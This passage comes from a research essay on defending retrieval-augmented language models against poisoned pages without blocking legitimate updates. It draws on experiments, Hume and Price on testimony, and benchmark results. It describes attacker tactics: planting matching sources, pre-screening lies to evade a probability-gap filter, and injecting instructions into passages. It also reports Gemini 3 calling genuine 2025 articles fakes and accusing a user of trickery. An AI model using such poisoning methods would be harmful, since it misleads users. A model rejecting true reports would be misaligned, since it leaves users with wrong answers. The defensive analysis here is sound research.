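| New fact about an invented person | Yes | No | 27–33% |
| Lie about an invented person | No | No | 29–34% |
| Lie about a known fact | No | Yes | 71–81% |
| Legitimate update of a known fact | Yes | Yes | 67–84% |

The share held back depends on whether the claim contradicts the model's knowledge, and hardly at all on whether it is true. Metales and Grabenheinrich also tried a signal that doesn't use the claim, the model's confidence in the first token of its own answer. This confidence separated lies about known facts from true new facts about as well as the gap did, with AUCs of 0.80 to 0.88. So the gap mostly detects that a claim is about something the model already knows.

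The 0.53 is partly a product of the design. The lies and the updates are the same kind of sentence from the same dataset, and only the experimenters' label differs, so no check based only on the bare claim could have done much better. The figure does not measure real news or propaganda. An actual successor is often a plausible one, such as the deputy, so the gap might be smaller in practice, but a careful attacker would name a plausible successor too. The experiment is best seen as a demonstration that the argument holds in working models and a measurement of how many updates a sensible threshold blocks.

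With a simulated judge that was right 90% of the time, the smallest model learned 90% of the updates without the gap filter and 24% with it. The filter reduced the share of lies about known facts that the model came to believe from 18% to 7%. The model also learned fewer true new facts, 60% instead of 79%.

The test data also makes the filter look more precise than it would be if lies were rarer. With equal numbers of lies about known facts and true new facts, 74% of the claims that the smallest model held back were lies. With one such lie for every hundred true new facts, the same error rates would reduce that share to about 3%.

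### Judges and trusted sources

An obvious remedy is to have another model judge each claim, along with its source if there is one. Metales and Grabenheinrich tried this with two judges, Phi-4 with 14 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion. They told each judge that any source in the prompt was correct. When a source backed a new fact about an invented person, Phi-4 accepted the fact 99% of the time and Llama 65%. When a source backed an update, they accepted it only 30% and 40% of the time. Even with the evidence in front of them, the judges were in effect checking updates against their own priors.

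Newer models may do much better. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced reference answers with wrong ones and had 13 models grade answers against them. On science questions with a random replacement, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. The drop nearly disappeared when the replacement matched what the model already believed, which points to the prior as the cause. The drop was also small for questions about fast-changing facts. Lee and colleagues suggest that models hold weaker beliefs about these facts. If so, judges resist updates least on the facts that change most often.

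However, a judge that always follows the source is only as reliable as the source. Metales and Grabenheinrich tested this with an "evidence route". If the gap filter holds back a claim but a trusted source states the same thing, the model learns the claim without consulting the judge. The share of updates learned rose from 24% to 98% when every true claim had such a source, and to 62% when half did. The model learned no lies through this route, but only because the experiment gave no lie a matching source.

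They then dropped that assumption, with sources for half of the true claims. When the attacker planted a matching source for 10% of the known-fact lies, the number of lies per 1,000 learned claims rose from 23 to 35. At 30%, it rose to 65, compared with 41 for the judge alone. Outdated sources also blocked legitimate updates. When 30% of the sourced updates came with a source that still gave the old value, the share of updates learned fell from 63% to 48%. Relying on sources shifts the problem from judging claims to judging sources, which helps only if sources are harder to forge than claims.

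An attacker with access to the model can also get past the gap filter by measuring each lie's gap in advance and submitting only lies with a gap below 6. About 23% of the known-fact lies qualified, and each of those was 4.4 times as likely as an average lie to pass both the filter and the judge. In the net-effect formula, such an attacker brings r<sub>l</sub> close to zero and leaves r<sub>u</sub> at 0.75, so the filter on its own loses true updates and stops almost no lies. Metales and Grabenheinrich conclude that the gap is useful for deciding which claims need evidence. This use reduced calls to the judge by 43%.

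### From learning to retrieval

Metales and Grabenheinrich study learning that changes a model's weights and didn't run a retrieval system on the same claims, but some of their results also apply to retrieval. The gap comes from the original model, so the rates in the table above would be the same if the claims had come from a search. The judges' behavior is also relevant, because each judge had a claim and a source in its prompt, much as a RAG system does. The shares of updates learned don't apply, since they also depend on the training procedure.

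Retrieved pages can also contain more than a bare claim. A news item may give the date of an appointment and the reason the previous head left, and other pages may confirm it. Astute RAG reads whole passages and resolved most of its conflicts correctly. So disagreement alone is not a sufficient test, but a check that also reads the text might be. However, Astute RAG's conflicts mostly concerned settled facts and involved no attacker who could invent the date and the reason too.

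The consequences of a mistake also differ in retrieval. Metales and Grabenheinrich prefer a strict threshold because a model that learns a lie may repeat it in every later answer. In retrieval, a lie affects answers only while the page is in the collection, and the operator can delete it. Rejecting a legitimate update also does more harm in retrieval because there is no time for review. Both differences weaken the case for a strict threshold.

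## Surprising testimony in philosophy and the logic of belief change

Philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century about when to believe a report that contradicts what we already know. They mostly discussed reports of miracles, but much of their reasoning also applies to a web page that names a new head of an agency. It also shows that a report of a more improbable claim is not necessarily more likely to be false.

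### Hume's rule

In 1748 the Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding*, proposed a rule for judging surprising testimony. We learn from experience how often a kind of event happens and how often a kind of witness gets things right. When a witness reports something that goes against all our experience, we have to weigh the evidence against the event against the witness's reliability. Suppose someone tells us that a dead man came back to life. Hume asks whether it would be stranger for the witness to be lying or mistaken, or for the man to have revived, and resolves to "always reject the greater miracle". By this rule, we should believe the report only if its falsehood would be stranger than the event, and even then with reduced confidence.

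Hume thought testimony could establish some strange events but not others. Earman discusses two of his examples in *Hume's Abject Failure* (2000). If writers in every language agreed that the whole earth was dark for eight days in January 1600, Hume would believe them. But if the royal physicians and all of Parliament swore that Queen Elizabeth died, spent a month in her grave and came back to rule for three more years, he would conclude that she had faked her death.

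The rule can mislead a careful person. John Locke told of a king of Siam who refused to believe that water in Europe froze in cold weather. The king had only ever seen liquid water, so his experience was perfectly uniform, but he was wrong. Hume granted that a rational person from a hot country wouldn't expect ice. A language model is in much the same position with events after its knowledge cutoff.

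### Price's lottery

Richard Price, the minister who had Thomas Bayes's essay on probability published after Bayes's death, replied to Hume in 1767 that we believe very improbable reports all the time and are right to do so. Earman reprints the reply.

Price imagines a newspaper that is right two times out of three. It prints nine unusual stories, such as someone reaching the age of 100 or a woman having triplets. If each event is rarer than a mistake in the newspaper, Hume's rule would have us reject all nine, but by assumption six are true. Lotteries make the problem worse for Hume. In a lottery with 50,000 tickets, any given number has a 1 in 50,000 chance of coming out first, and newspapers make mistakes much more often than that. Yet nobody doubts the winning number in the paper for that reason.

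The explanation is that a mistaken reporter could have named any of the other numbers. Let m be the chance of the event before anyone reports it, r the chance that the reporter gets the result right, and k the chance that a wrong report makes this exact claim. Then

$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{report}) = \frac{m\,r}{m\,r + (1-m)(1-r)\,k}$$

In 1814, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace considered an urn holding the numbers 1 to 1,000 and a witness, wrong one time in ten, who announces that 79 came out. In 10,000 drawings, 79 comes out about 10 times, and the witness reports it correctly 9 times. Some other number comes out in the remaining 9,990 drawings, and the witness misreports 999 of them. If the witness has no favorite number, these mistakes are spread evenly over 999 wrong numbers, so about one of them is a report of 79. Nine out of ten reports of 79 are therefore true, which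 matches the witness's usual reliability. With a million numbers in the urn, 90% of such reports would still be true, because true and false reports of 79 would become rarer by the same factor.

This changes if the witness chooses which false number to report. Suppose he has bet on 79 and names it in one of every nine wrong reports. Then 111 of the 999 wrong reports name 79, compared with the same 9 true ones, and the probability that a report of 79 is true falls to 7.5%.

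Laplace also considered an urn with 999 black balls and one white one. A witness who misreports a black ball from this urn can only call it white.

| Report | Chance that a wrong report says this (k) | True reports in 10,000 drawings | False reports | Probability that the report is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "79", from a witness with no favorite | 1/999 | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| "79", from a witness who has bet on it | 1/9 | 9 | 111 | 7.5% |
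| "White", with 999 black balls and one white | 1 | 9 | 999 | 0.9% |

Price saw that a motive to lie makes a report less believable. We would readily believe that number 1500 came out first in a lottery, he wrote, but we would hesitate over number 1. The two are equally probable, but number 1 makes a better story, so someone is more likely to invent it. He also imagined a group of people who bet on a number before the draw. They would doubt someone who knew of the bet and announced that their number had been drawn, but they would believe the same report from a stranger who had never heard of the bet.

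Price was wrong about the colored balls, however. He thought that any report from an honest witness who is right nine times in ten is 90% probable, even a report of the one black ball among 99 white ones. Earman shows that this is true if the urn holds one ball of each color, but that with 1,000 balls and only one of the reported color, the probability is 1 in 112. Price's reply to Hume therefore works for the lottery but not for the colored balls, where Hume's rule applies.

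### Which name, and who gains from it

An official's name is more like a lottery number than a white ball. In the agency example, the model gave B's name a tiny probability, but it would have done the same for almost any successor, and a false page could have named any of them. The rarity of the name therefore mostly cancels out, leaving the chance that A has left compared with the chance that someone planted the page, as in the earlier formula u/(u + a). A check that measures the probability gap still counts the rarity of B's name against the page.

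Whether the name tells us anything depends on whether liars favor it. Let b<sub>u</sub> be the chance that a real update would name B, and b<sub>l</sub> the chance that a lie would. The formula becomes

$$P(\text{true update} \mid \text{the page names B}) = \frac{u\,b_u}{u\,b_u + a\,b_l}$$

Suppose u is 0.1, a is 0.01, and 50 people are equally likely to succeed A. If forgers pick one of the 50 at random, b<sub>u</sub> and b<sub>l</sub> are both 1/50, and the page is 91% likely to be true. If the only likely forger wants to send letters in B's name, b<sub>l</sub> is 1, and the probability that the page is true falls to 17%. In tests of PoisonedRAG, the experimenters choose the false answer before they write the passages, so the attacker is like the witness who has bet on 79.

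In practice, a system rarely has information about whom a forger would name. If it has to allow for forgers who might favor any of the 50 candidates, b<sub>l</sub> drops back toward 1/50. Motive is more useful when the claim shows who would gain, as when a page names one company as the only approved supplier.

A yes-or-no claim is more like the white ball. If a model's prior is that a president is not in custody, the only false report that can contradict it is that he is, so k is 1. A surprising "yes" therefore needs a more reliable source than a surprising name does.

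### Earman against Hume's defenders

Earman, a philosopher of science, restated Hume's rule in terms of conditional probability. Let M be the miracle, t(M) the testimony that it happened, and E everything else we know. On Earman's reading, the testimony is good enough if

$$P(M \mid t(M), E) > P(\neg M \mid t(M), E)$$

The two sides add up to 1, so the rule only means that we should believe in the miracle if the testimony makes it more likely than not. Earman considers this correct but useless.

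Earman's more serious objection is to Hume's claim that uniform experience gives a "proof" against miracles. If a proof means a probability of 1, the miracle's prior probability is zero, and no testimony can raise it, since Bayes' rule multiplies the prior. Physicists have observed vast numbers of protons and never seen one decay, but they still run experiments to look for decay. By Hume's standard, as Earman reads it, those experiments would be pointless. A prior check that deletes every conflicting page has the same flaw, because it treats the prior as certain.

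Enough independent witnesses can make an unlikely event probable, as long as its starting probability is above zero. Suppose an event has a one-in-a-million chance, and each witness is nine times as likely to report it if it happened as if it didn't. By Earman's formula, six such witnesses make the event 35% likely and seven make it 83% likely. The calculation fails if the witnesses influence one another. Many people who say aliens abducted them tell similar stories, which Earman attributes to television and other media. Similarly, seven passages from one attacker provide no more evidence than one.

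Millican (2013), in *Earman on Hume on Miracles*, defends Hume on both points. Hume wrote that a weaker proof gives way to a stronger one, so by "proof" he can't have meant a probability of 1. And his rule is about kinds of testimony, which he weighs "considered apart and in itself". On this reading, we compare how often that kind of witness is wrong, f, with how often the event happens, m, and believe the report only if f is smaller. Millican shows that the rule is useful by applying it to a test for a rare disease, much like Axelsson's example, where following it rightly keeps us from believing a positive result. He credits Hume with anticipating psychologists' discovery of the base-rate fallacy.

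However, Millican concedes that the lottery refutes the rule even on this reading. He also cites a BBC radio report that Foinavon, a 100-to-1 outsider, had won the 1967 Grand National. Even if one such report in 20 contained a mistake, mistakes would be far more common than that particular result, and listeners would still be right to believe the report. He therefore suggests a revised rule, under which we should believe a report of M only if the chance of getting that report when M is false is lower than the chance of M itself. In the agency example, the chance that B is now the head is 0.1 × 1/50, or 0.002. If forgers pick names at random, the chance of a false page that names B is about 0.0002, so the revised rule lets us believe the page. If they want B in particular, the chance is about 0.01, and the rule does not let us believe it.

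*Of Miracles and Evidential Probability*, another defense of Hume, argues that his account of evidence isn't mathematical, so Bayesian formulas misrepresent it. That may be right, but it doesn't affect the arithmetic of the lottery, on which Earman and Millican agree.

### A logic in which new information always wins

Logicians have also studied how to take in new information, mostly without probabilities. In their models, a person either believes a sentence or doesn't, and the problem is to fit in a new sentence without contradiction. The dominant theory is the AGM model, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains, the model represents beliefs as a set K of sentences, together with everything that follows from them. Expansion, written K + p, adds a sentence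 p and removes nothing. Contraction, K ÷ p, removes p and enough other sentences that p no longer follows from the rest. Revision, K * p, adds p and removes whatever contradicts it. It combines the other two operations:

$$K * p = (K \div \neg p) + p$$

Suppose someone believes that A heads the agency and that A and B can't both head it, which implies that B doesn't. To accept that B heads the agency, the person must first stop believing that B doesn't, which means giving up at least one of the two original beliefs. The basic logic allows the person to give up either the belief about A, which leaves B as the only head, or the rule, which leaves the agency with two. Gärdenfors therefore added a ranking of beliefs by how much they help to explain other things. General rules usually rank above single facts, so the person would give up the belief about A.

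Revision in the AGM model obeys six basic postulates. One of them, called Success, requires that the new sentence always be among the resulting beliefs:

$$p \in K * p$$

The encyclopedia describes Success as the most controversial of the six. A person may reasonably find some statements too implausible ever to believe. Success also requires a person to accept contradictory input and, since everything follows from a contradiction, to then believe every sentence in the language.

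### Logics that refuse some inputs

Non-prioritized revision drops the Success postulate, so that new information doesn't automatically take priority over old beliefs. In Makinson's screened revision (1997), some beliefs form a protected core. The person revises by p if p is consistent with the core, and otherwise changes nothing. Credibility-limited revision, which Sven Ove Hansson and colleagues studied in 2001, uses a set C of credible sentences instead:

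$$K\,?\,p = \begin{cases} K * p & \text{if } p \in C \\ K & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In selective revision, a person can accept part of the input. Told that B has replaced A, for example, they might accept that A has left but not that B has the job. Fermé's thesis included an operation without Success.

Unfiltered RAG resembles AGM revision, since the designer intends the model to answer from the retrieved text even when it contradicts the model's prior beliefs. A prior check resembles screened revision, with the prior as the protected core. If the check relied on disagreement alone and the core contained all the model's beliefs, it would reject every sentence that contradicted any of them. The model could then gain new beliefs but never correct an old one. Published checks are less strict because several agreeing pages can outweigh the prior. They are closer to what logicians call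 semi-revision, which accepts a new sentence if it has more "epistemic value" than the beliefs that contradict it.

RAG matches AGM revision only loosely, though. Undefended models often reject inputs, as GPT-4o did with most of the single poisoned passages in Zhou and colleagues' tests. A search also returns several pages, and if they contradict one another, the system has to choose which to accept.

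Belief revision also changes what a person believes from then on, whereas retrieval doesn't change the model's weights. A model that reports B's appointment in one answer goes back to naming A in the next unless the retriever finds the page again. A rejected page has no lasting effect either, so a prior check compares each page with the same prior. In the logic of belief change, by contrast, some operations make a sentence more plausible without making it a belief, so a later report can succeed where an earlier one failed.

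Another difference is that these operations take only a sentence as input, with no information about the speaker. Applying Price's point about the man who knew of the bet requires knowing who is making the claim and why. In credibility-limited revision, the choice of C can take this into account, but the basic definition doesn't specify how to choose it. The designer of a defense has to decide how, or leave it to the model's judgment, as TrustRAG does.

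Logicians also distinguish revision, where someone learns more about an unchanged world, from updating, where the world itself has changed. Suppose you know that a table holds either a book or a magazine, but not both. If someone tells you that it is a book, you can conclude that there is no magazine. But if they tell you that they have just put a book on the table, the magazine may have been there already. Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon proposed attaching a time to every sentence to keep the two cases apart. A check would then find no conflict between "A headed the agency in June" and "B heads it in December", but the second sentence conflicts with the model's prior because the prior has no date.

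### Whether testimony needs independent support

Hume's rule assumes that we trust witnesses because experience has shown them to be reliable. Philosophers call this view reductionism because it reduces trust in testimony to perception, memory and inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* gives the usual definition, which is that a hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker is reliable, and that those reasons can't ultimately rest on testimony.

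Thomas Reid, a Scottish contemporary of Hume, held that we have a right to believe what people tell us unless we have a reason not to. He argued that people are naturally inclined to tell the truth and to believe others, and that they have some sense of whom not to trust. C. A. J. Coady revived this position in the twentieth century. He objected to reductionism partly because we can't check testimony in general without relying on more testimony. To confirm what Alice told us, we ask Bill, and to confirm that Bill is reliable, we ask somebody else. Reductionists reply that Reid's view makes us gullible, since it would allow us to believe an anonymous blogger just because we know nothing against him.

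The two sides disagree most about unsurprising reports. If a stranger tells you that your team won last night, Reid and Coady would let you believe it. A reductionist would want some reason to trust the stranger, though a modest one may do, such as that people seldom lie about scores. If the stranger instead says that your last-place team beat the champions by ten goals, the improbable score is a "defeater", a reason to think the report is false or unlikely. Both sides require that any defeater be answered before you believe the report, so Reid's presumption no longer settles the question, and the reductionist will want stronger evidence than before.

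A defeater can weaken over time. Suppose you return from six months at sea without news, and a stranger tells you that B heads the agency. This contradicts your belief, but you know that your belief is six months old. A follower of Reid can then say that you should trust the stranger, because your old belief now gives you little reason for doubt. A reductionist would agree about the old belief but would still ask how the stranger knows.

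Neither view does much to justify trusting what RAG retrieves. Reid's presumption rests on people's natural honesty, which is a poor basis for trusting a collection that attackers can add to. The reductionist's demand is even harder for a prior check to meet, because a language model learns mostly from text that people have written, so its prior is largely testimony. Price made a similar point about humans, observing in a footnote that most of what we call experience comes from other people's reports, so any argument that weakens testimony weakens experience too. Hume could at least compare a witness's report with things he had seen for himself, whereas a retrieved page that contradicts a model's prior is usually compared with older reports, all from before the model's training cutoff.

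## Events after the training cutoff and facts that change quickly

A page newer than a model's training data may report a new event or a changed fact. The model has no prior about a new event, such as a bridge collapse in October when its training data ends in June 2026. With a changed fact, such as B's appointment, the model still has a strong prior for A. A prior check causes most of its harm when a page reports a changed fact.

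### Why a changed fact is the harder case

If a user asks how many people died in a recent bridge collapse and the model recognizes that it lacks the answer, Astute RAG adds no passage from memory, so nothing contradicts the news reports. But after an agency changes its head, the model may still write a passage naming the previous one, and older pages give the same name. In its last step, Astute RAG has the model compare the candidate answers by source, frequency, confirmation by other sources and thoroughness. A short announcement from last week does badly on most of these criteria, which don't include recency.

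Metales and Grabenheinrich's filter, which held back most updates to known facts, stopped only about 30% of true claims about people the model had never heard of. But it was no better at stopping false claims about those people, so an invented report of a bridge collapse would get through about as easily as a real one. For new events, a prior check therefore blocks fewer true claims but gives little protection against false ones.

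The wording of a question can decide which case applies. Training data that ends in June 2026 can't include the winner of that year's World Cup, because the final was in July. But it does include an answer to the question of who the reigning world champions are, which is Argentina, the 2022 winner. The same is true of elections, annual prizes and monthly economic figures, so a model can easily answer a question about a new event with the previous result.

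New events can also contradict what a model learned in training, even if the user didn't ask about it. When ChatGPT denied Nicolás Maduro's capture, it had no information about the event, but its training data described him as Venezuela's sitting president. A bridge collapse in a small town would contradict very little of what the model learned. News that changes the most other facts is therefore probably the most likely to look false.

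Some defenses avoid the problem by leaving the prior out. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024), which introduced RobustRAG, assumes that the model's prior knowledge is unavailable or unreliable, since retrieval would otherwise be unnecessary. This assumption fits new events but not most trivia questions. Astute RAG is built on nearly the opposite assumption. Wang and colleagues found that when none of the retrieved passages helped, ordinary RAG scored over 50 points lower than the same model without documents, while Astute RAG came close to the no-document score. Falling back on the model's memory helps when that memory is right, but it returns the old answer when the fact has changed.

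### Astute RAG on questions about the news

Wang and colleagues' test with only unhelpful passages used questions built from news articles, but it couldn't show whether Astute RAG accepts a correct news report. Two later papers offer some evidence on this from RealTimeQA, a set of questions about current events. Both tested Astute RAG as a competitor to their own proposed defense. In *ReliabilityRAG*, Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) gave each model 10 or 50 search results for each of 100 questions from RealTimeQA and 500 from Natural Questions, and GPT-4o graded the answers. In *RADAR*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with DeepSeek.

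The table gives clean accuracy, in percent.

| Model | Passages | RealTimeQA, ordinary RAG | RealTimeQA, Astute RAG | Natural Questions, ordinary RAG | Natural Questions, Astute RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 10 | 75 | 35 | 70.2 | 27.4 |
| DeepSeek | 50 | 75 | 41 | 71.6 | 32.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 10 | 64 | 43 | 56.2 | 56.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 50 | 67 | 26 | 60.8 | 54.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10 | 77 | 60 | 66.6 | 59.0 |
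| GPT-4o-mini | 50 | 71 | 54 | 65.4 | 59.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10 | 64 | 66 | 58.4 | 62.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 50 | 62 | 68 | 55.0 | 64.2 |

Three of the four models lost 17 to 41 points of accuracy on the news questions, even without poisoning. These losses are far larger than the gains that Wang and colleagues reported on older questions. The obvious explanation is that the models' outdated beliefs overrode correct news reports. If so, the loss should be much smaller on Natural Questions, where most answers are old and widely known.

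Mistral-7B fits that prediction well. With 10 passages, it lost 21 points on the news and nothing on Natural Questions. With 50, it lost 41 points on the news and about 7 on Natural Questions. GPT-4o-mini fits it less clearly, with losses of 17 points on the news and 6 to 8 on Natural Questions. With only 100 news questions, the difference between two scores has a margin of error of about 13 points if we treat the scores as independent samples. GPT-4o-mini's loss on the news is larger than that, but the 9 to 11 point gap between its losses on the news and on Natural Questions could easily be chance.

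Llama-3.2-3B improved on both sets, though its gains on the news set are too small to mean much. DeepSeek's results contradict the prediction, because its performance fell slightly more on Natural Questions than on the news set.

### Evidence that the prior is responsible

The best evidence for the simple explanation comes from two other models in Chen and colleagues' paper, GPT-4o and Grok-4-fast. The paper doesn't report clean scores for them on these question sets, only scores under a weak attack, in which the last of 50 passages contains an instruction to give a false answer. With Astute RAG, the attack succeeded on 2–5% of questions in most cases and 11% in the worst, so these scores should be fairly close to clean accuracy. RADAR, the paper's own defense, is a better comparison than ordinary RAG, which the attack harmed much more than it harmed Astute RAG. RADAR has the model answer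 from each passage separately and keeps the passages whose answers agree, without asking for the model's own belief.

This table gives accuracy under that attack, in percent, with Astute RAG first and RADAR second.

| Model | RealTimeQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4-fast | 20 / 76 | 49.8 / 62.0 | 66.6 / 71.8 |
| GPT-4o | 43 / 75 | 50.8 / 68.8 | 68.8 / 72.2 |
| DeepSeek | 34 / 76 | 27.4 / 66.2 | 43.8 / 70.6 |

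With Grok-4-fast, Astute RAG was 56 points behind RADAR on the news, 12 on Natural Questions and 5 on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions. With GPT-4o, the gaps were 32, 18 and 3 points. We would expect this from a system that relies on the model's memory, which is good for trivia and poor for the news.

Shen and colleagues also tested Astute RAG under attack, placing a fabricated page, with its false text repeated ten times, first among 10 passages. On TriviaQA, GPT-4o-mini scored 43% with ordinary RAG and 66% with Astute RAG, apparently because the model's own knowledge helped correct many answers. On RealTimeQA, the score fell from 45% to 39%. Astute RAG therefore lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the news with or without a planted page.

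### Evidence that something else is going on

DeepSeek's scores are too low for an overly strong prior to explain them. A system that always followed the model's prior would score the same as the model does without documents. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Mistral-Nemo, which has only 12 billion parameters, answered 68% of TriviaQA questions correctly without documents. DeepSeek, a much larger model, answered 45% correctly with Astute RAG. The two papers sampled different questions and graded them differently, but DeepSeek is unlikely to know so much less trivia than Mistral-Nemo. Most likely, many of its answers followed neither the passages nor its memory.

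The attack results support this. In one test, Chen and colleagues put an instruction to give a false answer in the first of 10 passages. With ordinary RAG, DeepSeek answered 25 of the 100 news questions correctly and gave the attacker's answer to 74. With Astute RAG, it again answered 25 correctly but gave the attacker's answer only once. The other 74 responses could be outdated beliefs, refusals to answer or output the grader couldn't use, and the paper doesn't separate them. Shen and colleagues' grading prompt includes a category for questions the model didn't attempt, but they report only the share of correct answers.

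Refusals and outdated answers are different failures. If a system replies "I don't know" when asked who heads the agency, the user can look elsewhere, but if it replies that A is still in charge, the user may write to the wrong person. A drop from 75% to 35% could consist mostly of refusals or mostly of outdated answers.

In the same paper, DeepSeek scored 88 out of 100 for factual accuracy in short biographies with Astute RAG, against 77 with ordinary RAG. On Chen and colleagues' own set of 500 questions, most of which have answers that changed over time, it gained 3 points with Astute RAG in one setup and lost 7 in another. If outdated beliefs had caused its 40-point loss on RealTimeQA, they should have caused a large loss on those questions as well. Grok-4-fast lost 19 points on them, so its results fit that explanation better.

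Another possible explanation is that some models can't follow Astute RAG's long instructions. Wang and colleagues list this as a limitation, and say that longer inputs may make conflicts harder to handle. This could explain why Mistral-7B fell from 43% to 26% when the number of passages rose from 10 to 50. If the passage from memory acted like a vote, its influence should have shrunk, because it went from at most one document in 11 to at most one in 51. However, Llama-3.2-3B did well despite being less than half the size of Mistral-7B, and DeepSeek did badly, so a model's general ability can't be the whole explanation.

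How each team set up the method may matter more. Wang and colleagues reported gains on Natural Questions with all four of their models, including 8 points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. DeepSeek's loss of 43 points on the same question set is so far from these results that a mismatch between the prompts, the model and the grading seems likely. Teams usually put less effort into making a rival method work than into making their own work. Wang and colleagues also graded by string match, which checks whether the response contains the right answer, so a long reply that mentions several candidates may be more likely to be marked correct.

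The baseline may also account for some of the difference. For ordinary RAG, Shen and colleagues prompt the model to answer from the passages "and not prior knowledge", and to reply with keywords only. That suits news questions with good search results, though only 26% of the documents retrieved for the news questions contained the answer word for word. The share was 31% for Natural Questions, so poorer search results can't explain much of the difference between the two sets.

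The AI grader is a less likely cause. Shen and colleagues also turned the news questions into five-option multiple-choice questions, which a program can mark. With Mistral-7B and an injected instruction in the first of 10 passages, ordinary RAG scored 51% and Astute RAG 30%. This 21-point gap is the same as in the clean test with the AI grader.

### Old news and new models

RealTimeQA is now a poor test of recent events, because its latest public questions appear to date from 2023. Shen and colleagues took their 100 questions from RobustRAG's public files because the live set was no longer active. Chen and colleagues' scores on RealTimeQA are all whole percentages, which suggests that they used the same 100 questions.

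Grok-4-fast came out in 2025, so most of this "news" was probably old when its training ended. Its prior may even be newer than the expected answers. Suppose a question from 2023 asks who the prime minister of the United Kingdom is. The stored search results and the answer key both name Rishi Sunak, but a model from 2025 would answer Keir Starmer. If Astute RAG favors the model's memory over the passages, the grader marks the answer wrong even though it was correct when the model gave it. The prior would then lower the score without blocking a legitimate update.

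A model can also have trouble recalling an answer because few people ever wrote about it. News quizzes ask about details that people soon forget. A model may score low on such questions as much because the facts are obscure as because they are recent, and RealTimeQA scores don't separate the two causes.

The results show that Astute RAG can lose a lot of clean accuracy on questions about the news. The prior probably causes much of the loss with Grok-4-fast and GPT-4o, and perhaps with Mistral-7B, but it is probably a minor cause with DeepSeek. None of these results gives the update acceptance rate, because nobody recorded which questions had answers that contradicted the model's belief.

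### An experiment that would settle it

The most direct test would run Astute RAG on the same questions and passages with and without the passage the model writes from memory. A third version should replace the memory passage with one on an unrelated subject, so that the model still has to sort two kinds of document. Accuracy should recover in both altered versions if the memory passage causes the loss, but stay low in both if the model is struggling with the instructions. Zhou and colleagues compared TrustRAG with and without its memory passage, but they used Natural Questions, not questions about recent changes.

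The experimenters would also need each model's answers without documents. They could then sort the full system's responses into four groups: correct answers, repeats of the wrong answer the model gave without documents, refusals, and everything else. A strong prior should produce many repeats. DeepSeek's responses on RealTimeQA might be mostly refusals, which a change to the prompt could fix.

The questions should be a few months newer than the model's stated cutoff, since stated cutoffs are imprecise. They should include enough changed facts, new events and unchanged facts to measure each group. With 500 questions per group, the margin of error on a difference between two scores would be about 6 points instead of 13. If the prior causes the loss, the loss should be large for changed facts and small for new events.

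Removing the written passage leaves the belief in the model's weights. The model could still give A's group a higher confidence score because A matches that belief. A comparison with ordinary RAG on the same questions would show some of this effect, since the sorting and scoring steps give the belief more chances to influence the answer.

### Models that doubt today's date

The current year keeps changing, and a model's training data always points to an earlier one. In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy got access to Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release and told it the year was 2025. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, the model had training data only through 2024 and no internet connection at first, and it accused Karpathy of trickery. Once it could look things up, it accepted the date and apologized. It said it was "suffering from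 a massive case of temporal shock," according to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*.

Other users had similar experiences. Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025) mentions people on X who had tried to convince language models of who held political office, a real-life version of the agency example. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes how its writer asked Gemini 3 to edit a nonfiction newsletter about recent events in AI. The summary of the model's reasoning described the task as "a purely fictional scenario with 2025 as the date".

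A wrong belief about the date could damage a prior check more than a wrong belief about one official. If the model treats 2024 as the current year, every page from 2025 appears to come from the future, which is a reason to judge it implausible. The date of an appointment might normally make a page more credible, but here it would count against the page. The operator can prevent much of this by putting today's date in the prompt, though the date doesn't supply information about what has happened since training ended.

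Training against attacks might make this kind of doubt more common. In a discussion of *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, one commenter wondered whether Gemini's behavior was a side effect of making it resistant to prompt injection, since attackers often try to convince a model of strange things about its situation. Nobody in the discussion tested this guess. If it is right, a model could have something like a prior check built into its weights, and the operator couldn't switch it off as a separate step.

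These stories show that a capable model can reject true information about the present, but they don't show how often. They also concern a model that is now a year old. Karpathy's case is mildly encouraging for retrieval, because Gemini 3 changed its answer when it could search for itself. But by Karpathy's account, it had first dismissed articles and images from 2025 as fakes, which is the mistake a prior check makes when it rejects a legitimate update. Two months later, ChatGPT denied Maduro's capture, so the problem wasn't limited to Gemini 3.

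## Little-known people, places and works

A prior check can also reject a true page about a minor painter or a rural drainage board, even if the facts on the page haven't changed for decades.

### Why models recall rare facts badly

In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) tested how well models recall facts about little-known subjects, using a set of about 14,000 questions called PopQA. They randomly sampled facts of 16 kinds, such as a film's director or a person's occupation, from Wikidata and turned each into a question with a template. They used monthly Wikipedia page views to measure how well known each subject was. Without being given any documents, GPT-3 answered 35% of all the questions correctly, but only 19% of the 4,000 about the least-viewed subjects. A far smaller model, with 6 billion parameters, answered 15% of those 4,000 correctly, so size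 made little difference for the least-known subjects.

Retrieval helped most on rare subjects. A model with 2.7 billion parameters, given one Wikipedia paragraph per question, beat GPT-3 working without documents on the same 4,000 questions. On well-known subjects the paragraph helped little and sometimes made answers worse. Across all of PopQA, it corrected GPT-3's answer on 17% of the questions and made a correct answer wrong on 10%. The paragraph contained the right answer in 88% of the cases it corrected, but in only 14% of the cases it made wrong. Most of the new errors therefore came from poor search results, which is a fair reason to give the model's memory some weight.

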